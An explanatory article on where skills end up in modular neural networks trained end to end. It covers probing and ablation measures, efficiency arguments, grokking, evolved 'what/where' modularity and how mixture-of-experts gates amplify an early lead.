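# Predicting Where Capabilities Localize When Modular Networks Are Trained End to End

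## What is a modular network, and how can one tell which part holds a skill?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most are weights, each of which sets how strongly one simple unit, or "neuron", influences another. The network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A modular network contains modules, which are parts with their own parameters and a defined place in the architecture. A module might be an encoder that processes the input, a memory, or one of several parallel "experts".

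Engineers usually train all the modules together without deciding in advance what each one will do. The trained system has capabilities, or skills, that one can test separately, such as recognising a digit or recalling a fact, and each skill may depend on some modules more than on others. Localization is the degree to which a skill depends on one module and not on the others. Specialization is the degree to which a module contributes to one skill and not to others. If one of two modules recognises every digit and the other is unused, each recognition skill is well localized, but the first module is not specialized.

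Anyone who wants to inspect, replace or remove a skill would like to know in advance where training will put it. A common prediction is that a skill ends up in the module that can implement it most easily. Testing this prediction, or any rival, requires locating the skill after training, and the available measures disagree more often than one might expect.

### Training all the parts on one error

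Training starts from random parameters and a set of examples with known answers. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer: 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if the parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

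θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L the loss and η the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

End-to-end training applies the rule to all modules at once, with a single loss at the final output and no separate target for any module. Suppose module A turns the input into some pattern of activity h, and module B turns h into the answer. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for A's parameters is

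∂L/∂θ_A = (∂L/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ_A)

The first factor depends on B's current state, so what A learns depends on what B can already do with A's output. No term in the formula requires A to recognise digits and B to compare them, and two divisions of labour that give the same answers have the same loss.

Many modular networks also contain a gate, or router, a learned component that sets how much each module contributes to the output for a given input. If the modules are experts E₁, E₂ and so on, the output is g₁(x)·E₁(x) + g₂(x)·E₂(x) + …, where the gate computes the weights g from the input x. In a mixture of experts, only a few of these weights are nonzero, so each input or token passes through only a few experts. The same loss trains the gate and the experts.

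### Wiring and function

A small network from Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, is a convenient running example. It has two modules of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each module and an adjustable number of connections between them. Each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The network must name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. An engineer would have each module recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. But the loss does not require this, and with enough connections between the modules, either one can identify the other's digit too.

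Structural modularity is how separately the parts are wired. A standard measure, Q, compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share one would expect if the same connections ran at random. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the two modules that actually exist, then for this network

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q falls from 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules, when there are no connections between the two modules to 0 when every possible connection between them is present. With a tenth of those connections, 1,000 in each direction, Q is about 0.41.

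Functional modularity is the degree to which a network's parts do different things, and it can't be determined from the wiring alone. Béna and Goodman found networks with a high Q whose modules had hardly specialized. Neurons can also specialize without being wired apart. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they picked out the most important 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a variant of the problem that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

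### Containing, computing and needing

"Module A holds the skill" can mean that A's activity contains the relevant information, that A does the computation, or that the system needs A to perform the skill.

Suppose module A recognises the left-hand digit and passes its name to module B, which relays it unchanged, and the output reads only from B. Both modules contain the name, since an observer could read it from the activity of either, but only A computes it. The system needs both modules because removing either one loses the answer. If B also receives the left-hand picture and learns to recognise the digit itself, A still contains and computes the name, but the system no longer needs A.

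Trained networks show similar gaps. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models; its "attention" lets each position fetch information from earlier ones.) Nesting depth could be read from the network's activity, and on the harder versions of the task the readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting the directions that carried this depth signal did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, while blocking a randomly chosen link reduced it by 0.014. Further interventions showed, however, that the directions carrying the depth signal help determine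 where attention goes.

A network can also encode information by accident. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks trained on sentences encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require.

### Measures that read activity

The most common measure is probing. An experimenter freezes the trained network, runs many examples through it, records the activity of one module, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to read some property from the recordings. The probe's accuracy on fresh examples is the score. In the two-module network each module gets two probes, one for its own digit and one for its neighbour's. Béna and Goodman combine the two accuracies in a normalised score:

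specialization = (own − other) / (own + other)

If the probe predicts the module's own digit with accuracy 0.9 and the other digit with accuracy 0.3, the score is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The score ranges from −1, for full specialization on the other digit, to 1, for full specialization on the module's own digit.

The ratio does not show how high the accuracies are. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 0, and so do 0.2 and 0.2, although a probe can read both digits from the first module and almost nothing from the second. Béna and Goodman raise this problem and report that the raw accuracies ruled it out in their networks. The ratio also does not correct for chance. With ten digits, a probe that guesses has an accuracy of 0.1, yet accuracies of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5, the same as 0.9 and 0.3. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman,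 2025) uses a newer score, which rescales each accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, then takes the difference. With this score, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.67, while 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.22. Scores from the two papers are therefore not interchangeable.

A deeper problem is that a probe may learn the skill itself, so its success doesn't show that the module has it. When Béna and Goodman retrained only the readout from a module's 100 neurons, it classified digits very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained. The module's full activity still carried most of the original picture, so the new readout could learn to recognise the digits by itself. They therefore added a bottleneck of five neurons between module and readout, which can carry the identity of a digit but little of the picture. They trained the whole network on the main task, froze everything except the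 connections from bottleneck to readout, and retrained those connections to name one digit. A high score then means that digits were already recognisable from the bottleneck's activity before the retraining.

The bottleneck guards against leftover input, but a probe can also be powerful enough to memorise its labels. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that the same kind of probe be trained on randomly assigned labels, which only the probe itself can learn. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real property minus the accuracy on the random labels, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses this definition. A probe with accuracy 0.9 on the real labels and 0.8 on the random ones has a selectivity of only 0.1.

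One can also correlate a module's activity directly across examples, without a probe, by holding the left digit fixed, varying the right one, and computing how similar the activity stays. High similarity suggests that the module responds to the left digit and ignores the right. The similarity must be compared with a baseline, because activity patterns within a network tend to resemble each other anyway. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that one set of components in the language model Mamba-2 responded to two kinds of token with a similarity of 0.89 to 0.90. Random sets of the same size and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86, so the high similarity is weak evidence of a shared function. Disabling the components distinguished sets that the similarity scores could not. The 2025 version of Béna and Goodman's correlation measure corrects for the baseline by subtracting the average correlation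 across all digit pairs.

In networks with a gate, one can also use routing frequency, which takes less compute to measure. It is how often the gate sends each kind of input to each expert, compared with that expert's share of all inputs. An expert that receives 40% of the arithmetic tokens and 5% of everything else looks like an arithmetic expert, but the network may not depend on it for arithmetic. The gate may give the expert a tiny weight in the final sum, or a second expert may have learned the same skill, in which case the network can do without either one.

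### Measures that remove something

Ablation directly tests whether a skill needs a module. The experimenter measures accuracy on each skill before and after disabling the module. A module is specialized if disabling it sharply lowers accuracy on one skill but has little effect on the others. When the system doesn't output the result of each skill, as with the two digits, Béna and Goodman (2025) train one shared readout on both modules, mask one module, and check which digit the readout can no longer identify.

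"Disabling" part of a network can mean setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places these choices on a single scale and shows that zeroing and averaging are the same intervention at different strengths, some of them far outside the range that occurs in normal use. The choice sometimes matters little, as when Han and colleagues got similar results with all three.

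The more serious difficulty is redundancy, which can make modules seem unimportant when they are tested one at a time. If both modules in the two-module network can recognise the left digit, accuracy might be 0.95 with both, 0.95 with only A or only B, and 0.10 with neither.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, small components of the model's attention layers, are mainly responsible for producing that name. Removing all three lowered the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual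 effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported the same kind of compensation between whole layers of a larger model. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, some of the heads involved already push against the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads also takes away what they were pushing against, so not all of the compensation is repair in the ordinary sense.

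The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this with a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. When they removed neurons one at a time, one neuron looked irrelevant, yet cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. They then computed Shapley values, which come from game theory and average the effect of removing a part over all the combinations of other parts that might already be missing. By this measure, that same neuron was the most influential in the network. In the made-up example above, removing A has no effect while B is present but lowers performance by 0.85 once B is gone, so A's Shapley value is 0.425, and so is B's. Computing exact Shapley values for N parts requires testing 2^N combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to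 work from a sample.

Ablation can also make a part seem to hold a skill when it does not. Fakhar and Hilgetag recall an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled each transistor of a simulated microprocessor in turn and found some whose loss stopped one video game from starting but not others. Each of these transistors performed a simple operation that the game happened to require, not one specific to that game, much like the relay module that passes on a name it did not compute.

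A finer kind of ablation deletes only the direction in a module's activity that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this often fails to test whether the network needs the information the probe reads. Suppose the network writes the same value y twice, as the pair (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. In every network Jiang checked, a probe refitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy; in one case it went from 0.987 to 0.988. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. A deletion that leaves performance unchanged, like the one in the bracket experiment, is therefore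 weak evidence that the network doesn't need the information, unless someone has checked that the information was gone.

Learned weight masks identify weights that suffice for a skill. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) freeze a trained network's weights and give each one a switch that keeps or removes it. They train only the switches, on examples of one skill, with a penalty for every weight kept. The weights that remain form a subnetwork that can perform the skill. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which tests whether the skill needed them. Csordás and colleagues mask weights rather than neurons because a neuron can be just a "wire" that several computations share.

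In their clearest experiment, networks added two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. In a recurrent network, the mask for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the second. The inverted mask gave 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The network had learned addition twice, in separate weights, though one adder would have been enough.

Masks also have pitfalls. Because the switches are themselves trained, a good mask can find a working subnetwork even among random weights, so Béna and Goodman checked that masks did substantially better on trained networks. Counts of shared weights are also hard to interpret when one skill uses many more weights than another. In another of Csordás and colleagues' experiments, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The overlap, measured as shared weights divided by all weights used, could not have exceeded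 about 0.26, even if multiplication had used every addition weight.

### Double dissociation, and lesions that are not neurons

A single lesion that harms task X more than task Y may only show that X is more fragile. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation: one lesion harms X and spares Y, and another does the reverse. Networks often fail this test when researchers lesion neurons, and many researchers have concluded that such networks are not modular. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this conclusion does not follow.

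In a network with two neurons, skill X might depend on the sum of their activities and skill Y on their difference. Silencing either neuron damages both skills, so neither neuron looks specialized. But the skills are separate, because they lie along different diagonals in the plane of the two activities. One can delete the sum and leave the difference intact, or the reverse.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 simple cognitive tasks at once. They then took two tasks with no computation in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each network they searched for a transformation that sorts the activity into a block for the first task, a block for the second, and a remainder. The strictest kind of transformation may only reorder the units, a looser kind may rotate the whole space, and the loosest may also stretch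 and shear it within limits. They set one block to zero at every time step, transformed the activity back, and tested the network on 500 new trials per task. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max( min(intended drops) − max(collateral drops), 0 )

where the intended drops are the losses of accuracy on the targeted tasks and the collateral drops are the losses on the tasks that should have survived. An index of 1 would be a perfect dissociation.

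The result depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. With softplus, which has a lower limit but no upper limit, ranking units by how much they varied in each task gave an index of 0.59, and rotation raised it to 0.73. With tanh, which levels off at both ends, the same ranking gave 0.00 and the best reordering of units gave only 0.08. Rotation gave 0.37 and the loosest transformation 0.47, so examining the tanh networks unit by unit would have missed their specialization.

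A second experiment used ten tanh networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour and must report on one or the other, depending on a cue. Here even rotation found almost nothing, but the loosest transformation separated the two skills:

| Directions removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion block | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour block | 0.846 | 0.558 |
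| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Subtracting the larger collateral drop (0.036) from the smaller intended drop (0.314) gives an index of about 0.28 for these averages. The last row shows that the separation is partial, since both skills also depend on activity that belongs to neither block.

A flexible search might find a split in anything, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned transformations averaged 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for transformations fitted to shuffled answers. Among the 11 tasks, pairs that share their core computation never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. These controls make it hard to dismiss the dissociation as an artefact of the search.

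The same networks also show that a part can contain information without being needed for the task. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77, where 1 is perfect), yet deleting it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Jiang's warning applies here too, since the table shows that motion judgments did collapse once the deletion covered a block of many directions.

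A module in a designed architecture is a fixed group of neurons. If two skills each run across modules A and B, but along different directions, disabling either module will hurt both skills. The experimenter will find no localization, even though the network keeps the skills largely separate.

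## Why would efficiency decide where a capability ends up?

Probes and ablations can locate a capability only after training. To predict its location earlier, people often use the efficiency argument, which is that a capability will end up in the module where it takes the least work. For example, if a system has a lookup memory and a deep network, they might expect facts to end up in the memory, because looking up a fact takes less work than computing it.

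The argument that efficiency decides where a capability ends up depends on four assumptions. Several placements of the capability must reach equally low error, since otherwise error alone would determine the placement. Those placements must differ in efficiency, and training must favour the more efficient one. Finally, whoever makes the prediction must be able to rank the placements by efficiency before seeing the result. A prediction can rank them correctly and still fail if training doesn't respond to the kind of efficiency used in the ranking.

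### Two modules that can both double a number

Suppose a network has to learn y = 2x. Module A contributes a·x and module B contributes b·10x, where a and b are the only trainable weights. The output is then (a + 10b)·x. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over inputs whose mean square is 1, it comes to

L = ½ (a + 10b − 2)²

The loss is zero whenever a + 10b = 2. A can do everything (a = 2, b = 0), B can do everything (a = 0, b = 0.2), or they can share the work in any proportion. Which placement is cheapest depends on what one counts:

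| Cost | A does everything | B does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters in use | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplications per input | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers sent to the output | 1 | 1 |
| Squared size of the weights | 4 | 0.04 |
| Steps to halve the error, at step size 0.001 | 693 | 7 |

B's extra multiplication is by the fixed factor of ten, and the last row assumes that only one module is training. A needs less arithmetic, while B needs smaller weights and less time to learn. They are equal on the other two measures.

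If e is the current error, a + 10b − 2, the gradient is e for a and 10e for b. When training starts from a = b = 0, each step changes b ten times as much as a. Each unit of b also adds ten times as much to the output, so B ends up supplying 100 times as much of the output as A, or about 99% of the total. The final weights are about a = 0.020 and b = 0.198. Because training starts at zero and follows the gradient, it reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss contains no penalty on weights.

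The split also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a very common choice for large networks, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are, so all parameters take steps of roughly equal size. With Adam, a and b grow together until 11a = 2, and B supplies 91%.

The starting point can matter more than either rule. If training begins at a = 2, b = 0, the error is zero, so both gradients are zero and the whole skill stays in A, where it takes a hundred times the squared weight size that B would need. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, eventually moves the skill to B. As a shrinks, a small error appears, and the gradient corrects it mostly through b. With a step size of 0.01 and a penalty of (0.01/2)·(a² + b²), A's share of the output takes about 7,000 steps to fall to a half. If training instead begins at a = 0, b = 0, a single step of the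 same size gives a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, which is already within 1% of the right answer. Someone who stopped the first run after 1,000 steps would still find most of the skill in A.

If B took a hundred times longer to run, say by computing 10x through many unnecessary steps, none of these results would change, because L depends only on a and b. An ordinary prediction loss has no term for computation, but a designer can add one, such as c·(|a| + 100·|b|) with a small c, which penalizes each unit of b a hundred times as much as a unit of a. The penalty for one unit of output is then c through A and 10c through B, so training gradually moves the work to A.

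### Which costs does the optimiser respond to?

Learning time always matters, because a module with larger gradients changes the output sooner and leaves less error for the others to correct. Weight size matters when there is weight decay, and sometimes without it, as in the run that started from zero.

The loss doesn't fall when a parameter goes idle, so training doesn't directly favour using fewer parameters. Csordás and colleagues, for example, trained networks that learned addition twice, in separate weights. The loss also doesn't penalise arithmetic operations or communication between modules unless someone adds a term for them. Some designs do penalise communication. Coding-cost arguments for autoencoders, for instance, count the information that the encoder passes to the decoder.

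Designers more often limit resources than penalize their use, for example by fixing the number of neurons in a module or the width of the channel between two modules. A limit can rule out a placement by making it unable to reach low error. If B's channel to the output were cut, A would learn to double numbers regardless of the penalty on weights. A correct prediction in such a case is little evidence about whether training tends to find efficient solutions, since only one solution was possible.

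### Grokking as a test of weight size

The best evidence that training favours the more efficient of two solutions comes from grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. The usual task is modular addition. The network is given two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, such as 113. It first memorises the training pairs and fails on all others. Much later it switches to a general method that represents the numbers as angles and adds them.

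*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to weight size. In the paper, a circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Both the memorising and the generalising circuit can fit the training data perfectly, but cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, still falls as the right answers' logits grow. The loss therefore pushes weights up while weight decay pushes them down. The loss strengthens the more efficient circuit more, and weight decay weakens it less, so weight moves into it from the other circuit. The switch is delayed because the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

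Their simplified model gives each circuit i an adjustable strength wᵢ and a weight size Pᵢ, which is what the circuit needs at strength 1. In a network of κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength wᵢ needs a weight size of wᵢ^(1/κ)·Pᵢ. If all circuits give the same logits on the training data, the strengths that minimise the loss with ordinary weight decay are

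wᵢ ∝ Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)) if κ < 2

and if κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets everything. The two doubling modules are the case κ = 1. B needs a tenth of A's weight for the same output, so the formula gives strengths in the ratio 100 to 1, the same 99% as before. With two trainable weights multiplied together in each module, κ would be 2 and B would do all the work. The formula describes the best solution, though, and training may take very long to reach it.

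Varma and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength. Grokking occurred when the generalising table was more efficient than the other table but slower to learn. When they made the generalising table less efficient instead, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

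The more impressive evidence comes from predictions about real networks. A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every new training example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit should not. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should be more efficient, and a network that has already learned to generalise should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough subset. Nobody had reported this "ungrokking" before. Varma and colleagues trained small transformers on all 12,769 pairs and then on subsets, and accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply once the subset was small enough. The drop came at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. They also looked for networks that settle between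 the two circuits, which their theory allowed but did not require, and found clear cases in at least 6 of 200 runs.

These results support the claim that training can favour the solution with smaller weights, but they do not show that it favours a more efficient location, because both circuits were in the same one-layer transformer and differed in method. The outcome also depended on training history. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had first learned from the full set still reached that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the two figures should match. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

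### What later work has changed

Networks can grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues already acknowledged as the largest gap in their account. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) presents as counterexamples networks that grok modular arithmetic without weight decay and while their weights grow. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews similar findings from other groups and concludes that a decrease in weight size is neither necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it.

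The counterexamples are weaker against the efficiency claim itself, because efficiency is output per unit of weight, and a network's weights can grow while its outputs grow faster. The doubling example also shows that a preference for small weights doesn't require weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggested that gradient descent itself favors small weights, adding to the effect of weight decay. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because switching off weight decay would no longer remove the supposed cause.

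*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different reason why weight decay helps. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, without changing any answer. Eventually the numbers become so extreme that rounding errors stop the network from learning. Weight decay prevents both problems. On this view, it helps by allowing learning to continue, and not necessarily by favoring the more efficient circuit.

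Weight size still predicts when grokking happens, at least within one set-up. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grokking sevenfold, yet the total weight size when grokking happened stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Reducing the weight decay to a tenth raised this threshold to about 63, so it is not universal. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar thresholds in five networks of the same width, with a spread of about 15%. The activation function mainly affected how fast weight decay brought a network down to the threshold.

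The work with the most direct bearing on location is by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They asked how many neurons carry the generalising circuit in a layer of 256. If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, their effective neuron count is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

which is 256 if all neurons have equal outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training with Adam gave about 154. They then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, and the count rose to about 254. The networks used the same angle-adding method, and their training loss and total weight size stayed within a few percent. Accuracy on new pairs fell slightly, from 0.998 to 0.976.

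So two layouts of the same skill needed weights of almost the same size, and the learning rule determined which one formed. Weight decay still mattered, because a neuron stayed in use if its learning signal was large compared with the part of its update that does not come from the gradient, which in the main experiments was weight decay. In ordinary training, the network used the layer's neurons almost evenly when it first fitted its training data, and the circuit shrank to fewer neurons during the delay before grokking. Equalising the signals after grokking spread out a circuit that had already formed, without changing accuracy, so the layout wasn't permanent. Knowing that angle-adding needs smaller weights than memorising is therefore not enough to predict which of these layouts will form.

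### Separate modules for "what" and "where"

Even when it is clear how to measure efficiency, we can misjudge which option is most efficient. Primates use separate visual pathways to recognise objects and to locate them. A natural explanation is that one shared pathway would be less efficient, because the two tasks may require conflicting changes to the same neuron's weights.

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, tested this on small networks. The input was a 5 × 5 grid showing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, 81 images in all. Nine output units indicated the shape and nine indicated the position. A single layer of 18 "hidden" neurons connected the input to the outputs. In some networks every hidden neuron connected to both groups of outputs, and in others some connected only to the shape outputs and the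 rest only to the position outputs.

The split networks could learn better and form more efficient internal representations, but only when both halves had enough neurons. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) likewise summarise the finding in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, writing that the divided system does better if the hidden neurons are split in the right proportion. Even with this condition, the result seemed to confirm the intuition, and Jacobs, Jordan and Barto soon used the same task for networks with a gate.

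Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, tested whether the split would evolve on its own. He simulated a population of 200 networks, each starting with random weights and inherited settings for wiring and learning rates. The wiring settings determined how many of the 18 hidden neurons served shape only, position only, or both. Networks learned the task by gradient descent. The worst performers tended to be removed, and good ones produced offspring with slightly altered settings. When the networks learned with squared error, as in the 1989 study, the shared neurons almost disappeared. When they learned with cross-entropy, the population became completely non-modular and learned faster than the modular one. With 36 hidden neurons, the cross-entropy result held, but under squared error the split evolved only sometimes.

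The explanation lies in how each loss treats a confident mistake. An output neuron here squashes its input into a value o between 0 and 1, and the slope of that squashing is o(1 − o). If the target is t, the learning signals are

squared error: (t − o) · o(1 − o)

cross-entropy: (t − o)

Suppose the right output is 1 and a conflict between the tasks has pushed the network's output to 0.01. The squared-error signal is 0.0098, while the cross-entropy signal is 0.99, about a hundred times larger. Damage from a conflict therefore takes a long time to repair under squared error, so keeping the tasks apart is an advantage. The network repairs the damage quickly under cross-entropy and can benefit from more connections.

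Bullinaria (2007), in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, checked this with two more versions of squared error, now using 32 hidden neurons, populations of 100 and the number of passes through the 81 images as the measure of fitness:

| Learning rule | Wiring that evolved | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets 0 and 1 | separate | slowest |
| Squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9 | separate | slow |
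| Squared error, with 0.1 added to the slope | shared | nearly as fast as cross-entropy |
| Cross-entropy | shared | fastest |

Adding 0.1 to the slope raises the signal in the example from 0.0098 to about 0.11. This small change reversed the preferred wiring, which strongly supports Bullinaria's explanation. He also forced each rule to use the wiring that had not evolved, and each became slower. But the two rules that favour shared wiring still beat the other two even with separate wiring. When he let the loss evolve as a mixture of the two losses, it became almost pure cross-entropy, and the wiring became fully shared. With the loss free to evolve, the wiring stayed shared in networks with 9 to 1,000 hidden neurons.

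These simulations include an outer process that selects directly for fast learning, which ordinary training lacks. Bullinaria notes that gradient descent on a fully connected network usually spreads the work across the hidden layer, and that modules do not appear spontaneously. End-to-end training may therefore not produce separate modules even where they would learn faster.

### Limits on wiring

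Brains cannot connect every neuron to every other, so Bullinaria also capped the fraction of possible connections between the hidden and output layers. With 72 hidden neurons and cross-entropy learning, the number of shared neurons fell almost in a straight line as he lowered the cap, and reached nearly zero when the cap was one half. This happened at one half because a hidden neuron that serves only one task connects to 9 of the 18 outputs, so a fully split network uses exactly half of the possible connections. Evolution met the cap by deleting connections that joined a neuron to a second task, which worked better than deleting connections at random.

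The length of connections may matter as well as their number. Jacobs and Jordan found in 1992 that a bias towards short connections makes a network more likely to divide its tasks. Bowers and Bullinaria later simulated networks that grow from stem cells, and saw no modules until they limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. In *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity*, Bullinaria nevertheless restricted only the proportion of connections, because short connections might result from modularity that evolved for some other reason. Building them into the model could then assume what it was supposed to explain. His networks had no positions in space, so their modules cannot be a side effect of distance.

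Besides the 81 images, Bullinaria tested networks that receive two continuous measurements and must classify each new case in two ways, as an animal might judge from another's size and shape whether it is edible and whether it is dangerous. For one pair of tasks, with two classes in one and three in the other, shared wiring evolved when all connections were available, and separate wiring evolved once connections were capped at half. For another pair, with two classes each, separate wiring evolved in networks of 200 hidden neurons even with no cap and with cross-entropy available. The outcome varied with the overlap between the tasks, their relative difficulty, the number of classes and the complexity of the boundaries between them. Bullinaria found it hard to state any general rule for when modules would help an artificial network.

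## Does the module that learns a skill first keep it?

When the doubling network from the previous section started with the whole skill in module A, most of the skill stayed there for thousands of steps, even though B needed much smaller weights. So an early lead can last, and in a network with a gate it can also grow, because the module that does slightly better gets more of the training and improves faster.

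### How a gate enlarges a small lead

Jacobs and Jordan (1990), in *A Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture*, give a learning rule that makes this loop explicit. The gate computes a score sᵢ for each module and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If eᵢ is module i's squared error on an example, training adjusts the gate and the modules together to maximise

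ln Σᵢ gᵢ · exp(−eᵢ / 2σ²)

The variance σ² determines how much a difference in error matters. Each module's share of the sum is its credit for the example:

hᵢ = gᵢ · exp(−eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(−eⱼ / 2σ²)

One can read gᵢ as the probability, before seeing the right answer y*, that module i is the one to trust, and hᵢ as the same probability after seeing it. The gradient for the score sᵢ is hᵢ − gᵢ, so training shifts the gate toward modules whose probability rose once the answer was known. The gradient for module i's output yᵢ is hᵢ · (y* − yᵢ) / σ², so each module learns from its error in proportion to hᵢ.

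Suppose two modules start with equal gate weights and squared errors of 1.0 and 1.2, and the variance is 0.1. The exponents are −5 and −6, which gives module 1 a credit of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Now let each round add hᵢ − gᵢ to the scores, and let each module close a fifth of its remaining gap to the right answer, multiplied by its credit:

| Round | Gate weight of module 1 | Squared error of module 1 | Squared error of module 2 | Credit of module 1 |
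|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

By the fourth round, module 2 has almost stopped learning, although it may have been just as capable as module 1. This result depends heavily on the variance. With the same errors, module 1 would receive only 52% of the credit in the first round if the variance were 1, and more than 99.99% if it were 0.01.

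The loop doesn't depend on this particular loss. If training minimises the squared error of the blended output instead, the chain rule multiplies each module's gradient by its gate weight, so a module with a small weight still learns slowly.

The table covers a single kind of input. The gate's choice depends on the input, so the same loop can assign a different kind to module 2, and the modules then divide the work. Jacobs and Jordan trained six modules to control a simulated robot arm. The gate received the identity of the arm's payload but not its weight. The network came to use different modules for light, medium and heavy payloads.

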